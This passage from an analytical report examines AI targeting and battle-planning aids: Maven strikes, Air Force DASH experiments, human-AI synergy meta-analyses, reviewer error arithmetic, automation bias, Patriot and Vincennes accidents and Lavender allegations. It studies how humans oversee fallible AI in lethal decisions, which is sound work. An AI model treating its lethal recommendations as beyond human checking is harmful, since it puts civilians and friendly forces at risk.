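Nearly all the public figures on these systems measure speed, volume or the number of users, which can all increase while target identification gets worse. A total of targets struck counts a missile launcher the same way as a building mistaken for a military one. The war in Iran included the accidental bombing of a school, and Pirate Wires' *How the military is using Palantir* discusses the possible causes. The mistake alone doesn't establish that software caused it. To find out, investigators would need the record of who or what first proposed the target, what the staff checked, and who approved it.

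Accuracy is easiest to measure in exercises. At Scarlet Dragon, the organisers know where the practice targets are, so they could count how many the software missed and how many harmless objects it flagged, then check which of those errors the staff corrected. Some of the results might have to stay secret, but commanders would learn far more from separate error rates for trucks in clear weather and in fog than from the number of recommendations an hour.

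Errors in war may take years to come to light. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound being raided. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

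If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test that scored only detections would have counted Barisha as a success. The failure was in working out what the vehicle meant, which Endsley calls comprehension. Faster perception gave the commander one more thing to interpret in the middle of a raid.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm increased after US forces started using them, but that doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Which strikes used the software remains classified, and the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

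There is even less public evidence on how often the human approver changes anything. A commander who accepts 98 of 100 recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. To know which, we would need to know whether the two rejections were right and how many of the other 98 should also have been rejected. Trainers could find out by planting bad recommendations among the good ones. The US Air Force has begun to compare crews with and without AI in its DASH experiments. Journalists have obtained claims about errors and checking times for Israel's Lavender system, which marked people as suspected militants. Officials have given no comparable figures for Maven in Iran.

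Probasco, Toner and their colleagues recommend that military units record flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the services already report other mishaps. They also want units to qualify the people who operate such systems in lethal operations, and they warn that organisations with faster tools are tempted to cut staff and rush decisions. The Pentagon has been cutting some of the offices that could do this work. According to a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, cited by SoylentNews, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

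## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways people and AI can do better together. Augmentation means that an officer with AI does better than the same officer without it, and synergy, the stronger result, means that the pair also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough to justify buying the software, but synergy matters more for deciding whether a person should stay in the decision. If the AI alone does better than the pair, the person makes the average decision worse, though there may still be legal or moral reasons to keep them.

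The US Air Force has measured part of this in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, held in unclassified offices in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can join. Each experiment lasts about two weeks. Programmers write software, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from screens, use it in simulated battles. The Air Force has broken command down into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each experiment in 2025 covered one small part of that work.

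### Three sprints in 2025

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a military team wrote the software. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), describes how American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. The average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

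These results mix two comparisons. The sevenfold figure is for people working with the software, while the numbers of problems and solutions are for the software alone, so the results don't show how many problems people and software solved together. The order of the phases is also a weakness. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* confirms that the staff worked without AI first, so they had already practised by the time they used the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could explain part of the gain. Starting half the crews with the software would have controlled for practice.

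In DASH 2, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target. Developers watched them do this by hand, then built tools that gave the crews a ranked list. Seven teams took part, one of them military. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), an official account from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), says the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software.

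Officials gave different figures for speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines were sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on it, gave the times in the table below to reporters from outlets including Breaking Defense (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025) and The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

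| Who gave the figure | People alone | With AI | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | Not given | Not given | 16 times |
| An airman who took part, in DefenseScoop | About 10 minutes | "Much faster" | Not given |
| Claude, in Breaking Defense and The War Zone | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 120 times for the set, 400 times per option |
| Official account, Department of War | Not given | Under 10 seconds | Not given |

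If people took 16 minutes and the machines were 16 times faster, the machines took one minute, not eight seconds. The 16-fold gain might include the time people spent reading the list and choosing from it, although Ohlund described it as the speed of the recommendations. A figure that included that time would be more useful to a commander, who can't act until somebody has picked an option.

The volume of output creates a similar difficulty. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One person checking them all in that hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. Operators will look at the top of the list, so whether the first few options are valid matters much more than how many there are.

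The official account put the software's accuracy on par with people's, but Claude said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software recommended without accounting for cloud. Both statements can be true if the crews made as many mistakes as the software. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund estimated that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

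Claude's remedy was to keep a human in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the options work. But as Breaking Defense points out, subtle errors are harder to catch than obvious ones and take more expertise to correct. Anyone would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but an infrared weapon on a ranked list looks reasonable to an operator who has forgotten about the cloud cover.

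DASH 3 followed in September 2025. Its task was to draft whole courses of action, such as a plan for a bomber that included a route, refuelling, reconnaissance and a way to suppress air defences. Six companies and one military team built tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to the official release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, and the best one reached 97 percent.

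### The 97 percent machine

The large gap of 49 percentage points in DASH 3 is between the best of several machines, at 97 percent, and people's typical results, at 48 percent. The release gives no score for the other machines or for the best crew. Picking the best machine after the test also inflates its score. If seven equally good machines each produced valid plans 80 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top machine would score close to 90 percent on average through luck alone. Luck of that size would not explain the whole gap, but it is a reason to test the winning machine again on new problems.

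The people were also working outside their normal training, Ohlund said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of them knew air operations, but the scenarios included a drifting navy ship and an unexplained electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers gave the crews an hour and deliberately put them under stress. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

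This is a fair test of a staff facing an unfamiliar problem in a hurry, which happens in war, but a poor guide to how an experienced crew would compare with software on a familiar airstrike. The best machine also had a good deal of help from its developers, who had adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to do the same work and keep doing it as the facts changed.

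The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2. Organisers added weather by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now handle cloud.

The Air Force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense, but neither its article nor the official release names the judges, defines a viable plan or says whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. If they knew, their expectations could have affected the scores in either direction. Having officers from outside the programme score the plans in a common format would remove most of this doubt with little effort.

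Even a perfectly fair version of this comparison wouldn't show whether people and machines plan better together than either does alone, because it only compares one with the other. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machine's drafts as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If operators turned those drafts into better plans, that would be evidence for keeping operators involved, but the release gives no scores from before and after their changes.

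Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently. The results she cited, the time savings and the larger number of options, show only that machines help people. To test her claim, the Air Force would have to compare scores for the machine's unedited plans with scores for plans people made with its help. The official accounts of the three sprints report no such comparison.

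### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined AI tools for three planning functions at an event called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each simulation, one tool proposed actions, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third added supporting forces to make a full plan. Different teams had built the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

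Quality matters more when tools are linked, because each one starts from the output of the one before. If three linked tools were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. A person checking the output between tools could stop some errors from spreading, but would slow the process.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. The team had gained a week's practice by then, and developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the software in response to their comments. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the volume and quality of plans rose markedly in the second week. It is hard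 to tell how much of that came from better software rather than practice. The Air Force also asked the operators to act as expert evaluators of the AI. This is a good way to find faults, but measuring quality requires judges who did not help build the tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and described only initial trends, mainly faster decisions.

On 8 September 2026, the Space Force (2026) announced a further DASH that had already taken place. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* is dated 23 July. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, writes that software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened, so operators and developers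 could see the difference immediately. Her account gives no performance figures, but it quotes Frost as saying the event demonstrated that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. That is a benefit, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be more like war. Such problems would also be harder to score, since two experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is good. The choice of judges would then affect the result even more than it could in DASH 3.

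### What experiments outside the military have found

Researchers have tested synergy much more directly with civilian tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74 percent of people working alone. But pairs scored 0.23 lower on average than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, a small but statistically significant loss.

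The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Two experiments from one research group illustrate this. Both used the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Both results fit the explanation that people improve on the AI's decisions when they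 know when to overrule it, but that remains a hypothesis.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

It isn't obvious whether military planning is a creation task or a decision task. Drafting a course of action resembles a creation task, which suggests a team could do well. But in DASH 3 the best machine was far ahead of the people, and the civilian results suggest that people tend to worsen the performance of a machine that is better than they are. Choosing from a ranked list, as in DASH 2, is clearly a decision task. Ohlund seems to want more of this. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes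 a human on the loop as someone who makes final decisions after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. That person only chooses, which is the kind of work where pairs have done worse.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Their data release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers. Pairs of people and AI again beat people alone, this time by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

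The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Those 171 may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, only a large number of errors could turn a loss of that size into a gain, and the earlier study, in which people did this work, also found a loss.

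The newer analysis also suggests that dividing the work helps. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The paper acknowledges that other features of those experiments could explain the link. In the earlier study, only 3 of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to establish anything. The newer result does fit what happened in DASH, where software could keep track of fuel, ranges and routes for hundreds of plans while the battle manager concentrated on what the data left out, such as the cloud over the target.

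Explanations are less certain to help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one, the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. The DASH 2 software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made the battle managers more confident. It would take an experiment to find out whether the reasons also made them more accurate.

These findings may not apply to a command post. The participants included students, doctors and people doing paid tasks online, and results varied enormously between experiments. A trained crew might be better at judging when to overrule a machine, but stress and lack of time could make that judgment worse. Still, the civilian evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that adding a person to a good machine always improves the results.

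### When human review helps

A little arithmetic shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share w of the correct outputs, for instance by replacing a sound plan with an unsound one. Review then removes ce errors and adds w(1 − e) new ones. It lowers the error rate only if

w(1 − e) < ce

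About 70 percent of the DASH 2 tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,000 plans would include 300 bad ones and 700 good ones. A reviewer who corrects half the bad plans removes 150 errors, so review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 150 of the good plans, or about 21 percent. The best machine in DASH 3 was wrong 3 percent of the time. At that rate, the same reviewer would correct 15 of 30 bad plans, and review would reduce errors only if the reviewer spoiled fewer than 15 of the 970 good ones, or about 1.5 percent.

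| Machine's error rate (e) | Break-even w if the reviewer corrects 25% of errors | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.7% | 21.4% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

As a machine improves, a reviewer has to be much more careful about interfering, even if he or she still catches the same share of its errors. That share may fall, because people who rarely see a machine fail tend to check it less (automation bias). In the experiment by Rovira and colleagues, bad advice did more damage when it came from the more reliable aid. If the reviewer of the machine with a 3 percent error rate caught only a fifth of its errors, he or she could spoil only about 0.6 percent of plans before doing more harm than good.

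The AI's error rate was 27 percent in both the hotel and bird experiments, but people improved on its accuracy only with the birds. To raise accuracy there from 73 to 90 percent, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors and spoiled no more than about 14 percent of its correct answers. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. A force therefore can't tell from the machine's test scores alone whether human review is worthwhile. It also has to test the reviewers on the same task.

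Whether review helps depends heavily on what reviewers do after rejecting a plan. Suppose the machine's plans are valid 97 percent of the time and reviewers reject half of the bad ones. If they write replacements that are valid 48 percent of the time, like the crews' own plans in DASH 3, review does harm when they also reject more than about 1.4 percent of the good plans. If they instead take the machine's next option, and it is as likely to be valid as any other, review helps as long as they reject bad plans more often than good ones, which is a much easier standard to meet. For a reviewer who is good at spotting faults but slow at planning, a button to request another option may be more useful than having to write a new plan.

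This only works if the machine's errors are independent. If the tool leaves the cloud out of one option, it will probably leave it out of all ten, and a reviewer who rejects the first infrared weapon may be offered another. To fix errors like that, someone has to correct the information the plans are based on.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but a spoiled plan might cause only an hour's delay, while an uncorrected error might kill people in a school. If an uncorrected error is ten times as harmful as a spoiled plan, a reviewer who catches half the errors of the machine with a 3 percent error rate can spoil about 15 percent of its good plans before review does more harm than good. This is the best argument for keeping a person in lethal decisions even when the machine is more accurate on average. It applies only if the person catches the harmful errors, and the half they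 catch could be the trivial ones. In air defence, overruling the machine when it is right may be the more harmful mistake, because rejecting a correct warning can lead to the loss of the ship.

The DASH organisers could measure c and w without a new kind of experiment. They would save the machine's first choice on each problem before an operator sees it, save the plan the crew finally approves, and have judges score both without knowing which is which. Cases where a bad first choice became a good final plan would give c, and cases where a good first choice became a bad one would give w.

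## When do soldiers trust machines too much or too little?

A reviewer who trusts a machine too much lets its mistakes through, and one who trusts it too little rejects good advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research from several fields, calls these failures misuse and disuse. Its example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Its example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

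They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Reliance is a behaviour, so trust and reliance can change independently. A soldier may trust a route planner but have no time to start it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because the map is lost.

A soldier's trust can also match a machine's average reliability but be wrong for individual tasks. Suppose software recognises tanks correctly 95 percent of the time and armed people 65 percent, and a platoon leader treats it as about 80 percent reliable for both. The leader will check its identifications of tanks more than necessary and its identifications of people too little. Lee and See therefore argue that trust should be specific to each function of a machine and should change when conditions do,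 for instance when fog comes in.

### Familiarity, workload and haste

Familiarity usually raises trust. In one study that Lee and See describe, pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. People learn what a machine can do mainly by using it, so soldiers who distrust a machine may leave it unused and have no chance to change their minds. Early failures reduce trust for a long time, even if the machine later improves. A small fault with erratic effects can reduce trust more than a large constant one, because people can correct for a constant error, such as a rangefinder that always reads 50 metres too far.

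A long run of success can lead people to trust a machine too much, especially when they are busy. In flight-simulation experiments, participants who had other tasks to do often missed failures in highly reliable automation. In another study, people who only had to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Researchers repeated the multitasking experiment with very experienced pilots, and then with rarer faults, and got the same result. Experience alone therefore does little to prevent overreliance, which is a problem for any plan to have one operator supervise many robots.

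Time pressure can make people rely on a machine too little or too much. If a machine takes effort to set up, someone in a hurry may do the job by hand. If the machine has already produced an answer, as air defence systems do, someone in a hurry has no time to check it. Some researchers have proposed giving automation final authority when a decision is too urgent for people. That makes sense only where the machine is right more often than a hurried person would be, and the two Patriot accidents of 2003 show how hard that is to know in advance.

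### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

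FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The Patriot's computer on the ground then compared the approaching aircraft with its stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles and found a match. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes these criteria as very broad, covering missiles from around the world.

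The operators then saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot screens show the computer's conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains, so the crew saw the classification more readily than the evidence for it. They queried the object's IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder and got no reply. This check could not distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither would have replied.

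The battery was also operating autonomously, which here means that its crew was working apart from the wider air defence network, because it lacked its full communications equipment. The crew could not easily ask whether another radar had followed the same object from Baghdad. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, while The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) gives the crew 60 seconds to decide. Both figures could be right, since the longer one includes the interceptor's flight and whatever the crew did before the final decision.

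US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reproduces the British Board of Inquiry's list of eight contributory factors, which include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the routing of aircraft. If the crew trusted the machine too much, they were largely doing what their organisation had taught them.

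On 2 April, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person made them ready. The Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready. Because the firing software was still in automatic mode, this order removed the last barrier to firing, and the system launched at once and hit White's jet, which was in the way.

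A person took the decisive step here but apparently thought of it as preparation. This is a failure of specific trust in Lee and See's sense. Someone can know that a system is fallible and still misjudge what it will do in its current mode.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. It also found that combat identification had performed poorly and that the Army could not combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The panel called the problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

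At least in the Tornado case, missing data probably mattered more than any lack of human involvement, since the crew that fired did take part in the decision. A second approver would have added little if they had seen the same icon and the same lack of a transponder signal.

The panel still judged the Patriot a substantial success. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles as well as the two friendly aircraft. Nearly one in five of the objects destroyed was therefore friendly. Because there were tens of thousands of allied flights and very few enemy missiles, a system could classify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of its recommendations to fire. An operator who knew only its overall accuracy would trust those recommendations far too much.

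### When the machine was right

The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, although the data from its Aegis air defence system were correct.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis picked it up within a minute or so. A crew member checked a list of commercial flights but did not find it. Another reported an IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly because his equipment was still set to receive signals from the airport area, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground. The word "F-14" then spread through the ship's combat information centre.

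From that point, crew members interpreted what they saw as an attack. They reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing steadily along a commercial air route. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

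In 1988, the captain of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after his crew told him it was descending, although the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. He relied on reports that contradicted the machine, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, does not explain the mistake. Disuse doesn't quite explain it either, because nobody decided that Aegis was unreliable. Part of the trouble was how the system presented its information. The large displays did not show altitude, and crew members had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A simple arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

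It is difficult to give crews a general instruction based on these accidents, because questioning the computer might have saved the Tornado, while believing it might have saved the airliner. Both crews needed another piece of evidence that did not depend on their first impression, and enough time to look at it.

### Twenty seconds per name

The most serious recent allegations of overreliance concern Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The army had approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred by hand and finding the system about 90 percent accurate. One officer described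 spending 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was male.

The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to check independently whether each target met the legal definitions and the army's own rules.

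If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. At a 10 percent error rate across the list, about 3,700 people would have been on it wrongly. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch women the system had marked by mistake but not civilian men, so the review would have missed most of the errors it was supposed to prevent.

Automation bias only partly describes what the officers alleged. A biased reviewer trusts the machine more than the evidence warrants, but these reviewers reportedly knew the error rate, and their commanders had accepted it. Even if the reviewers' trust had been perfectly calibrated, so that they expected one name in ten to be wrong, the strikes would still have gone ahead, because calibration only helps if the organisation lets people act on their doubts.

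The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a rule can require independent examination even if approvals take 20 seconds in practice. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, what material they opened and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) make a related argument about command in general. They argue that more human oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse, and that the organisation around the machine is the hardest part of trust to get right. Lavender would fit that argument well because, as the officers described it, a person gave approval but had too heavy a workload to do much more than that.

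### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Accidents show how trust can fail but not how often it does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

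Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured and the time limit was seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

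People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. In this design, a recommendation contradicts the first answer only about half the time, so if people switched only when contradicted, they gave way in nearly half of those cases. They also had good reason to want help, since on average they had got just 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance.

People followed a human adviser more often than an AI one when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but they followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing. The researchers suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a half-trained analyst.

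For their main finding, the researchers combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index, and estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after advice from an AI.

| Measure of background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
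| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew nothing about AI were somewhat wary of it, those who knew a little followed it most, and those who knew a lot followed it less. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The middle group is the most worrying for armed forces, because a short introductory course could move recruits from wariness to overconfidence.

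People who switch their answers less often are not necessarily better at judging advice, since someone who ignored all advice would never switch. A more useful measure is the share of improvements among switches that changed whether the answer was right. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This suggests that people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than merely resisting advice.

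The top of the curve calls for caution because it is based on few participants. The average score on the index was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The participants were also in no danger. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for military personnel because those who identify aircraft are relatively junior and there is no reason to expect them to judge differently. But the earlier finding that pilots relied on automation more than students did is a reason to expect a difference. The experiment is good evidence that a little knowledge can increase reliance, but it doesn't show where an army's own soldiers are on the curve.

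### Asking soldiers

Surveys of military personnel come closer to studying the people who would use these systems, though they mostly measure attitudes. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground and found that these personnel tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, particularly when friendly troops were in danger. Those drones had remote pilots, so the finding shows a preference for a pilot at the scene and is little guide to trust in software. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, asked officers at American war colleges about hypothetical AI-enabled systems and reported in 2023 that support for a system did not always match trust in it. An officer may support a weapon without trusting it because a rival is building one.

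How much people say they trust a machine can also be a poor guide to how they use it. Lee and See cite research in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to neglect the automated aids. In another study, people whose questionnaire answers rated them as complacent about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those rated less complacent detected only 18.7 percent. A force that selected its drone supervisors by questionnaire could therefore choose people who miss more failures.

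Watching what operators do when the machine is wrong gives better evidence of whether their trust is calibrated than a survey does. At Scarlet Dragon, for example, soldiers switched off algorithms in bad weather. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also looked for objective measures of pilots' trust in AI during dogfights.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training people on known failures is among the best-supported ways to help them trust a machine appropriately. Lee and See describe a study in which air traffic controllers learned when a decision aid was reliable, and their trust became more appropriate. In another study, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. People will rely sensibly even on faulty automation if they know what the fault is. But training can't cover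 failures that nobody has found. Patriot operators could have learned to doubt an anti-radiation missile symbol only if someone had told them how broad the classification criteria were.

Handing the task back to people now and then has also worked in the laboratory. Participants in a flight simulation who took over engine monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at noticing automation failures afterwards. A command post could do the same with little effort by having staff identify some targets without the software each shift.

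Confidence displays have a more mixed record. In one experiment, people gave more weight to reliable sources of information when brightness showed how reliable each source was. But a display can change how much people trust a machine even when the machine stays the same. More realistic images made people rely more on target cues, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly. A confidence score is also only as good as the software's estimate of its own uncertainty. The Tornado met the stored criteria for a missile, so a score based on those criteria might well have been high.

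Explanations, which raised battle managers' confidence during DASH 2, are even harder to judge. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but not necessarily the team's performance.

Their own proposal combines confidence scores, explanations and a level of autonomy that rises and falls with trust. They simulated using it to plan an attack on air defences in a coastal city. At first, trust and the AI's authority rose together. Then, when uncertainty was high, trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. Because the researchers chose the starting values, such as 0.40 for trust, and the equations that linked them, the simulation shows that such a system could be unstable, but not whether soldiers would behave that way.

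*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recommends that forces teach operators about the weaknesses of humans as well as machines, monitor operators' performance, and introduce AI gradually. The evidence comes mainly from cars and airliners. For example, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the vehicle in front. This makes the proposals plausible, but a crew under missile attack would stop paying attention for different reasons than a driver alone on a motorway.

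### One handler, one machine

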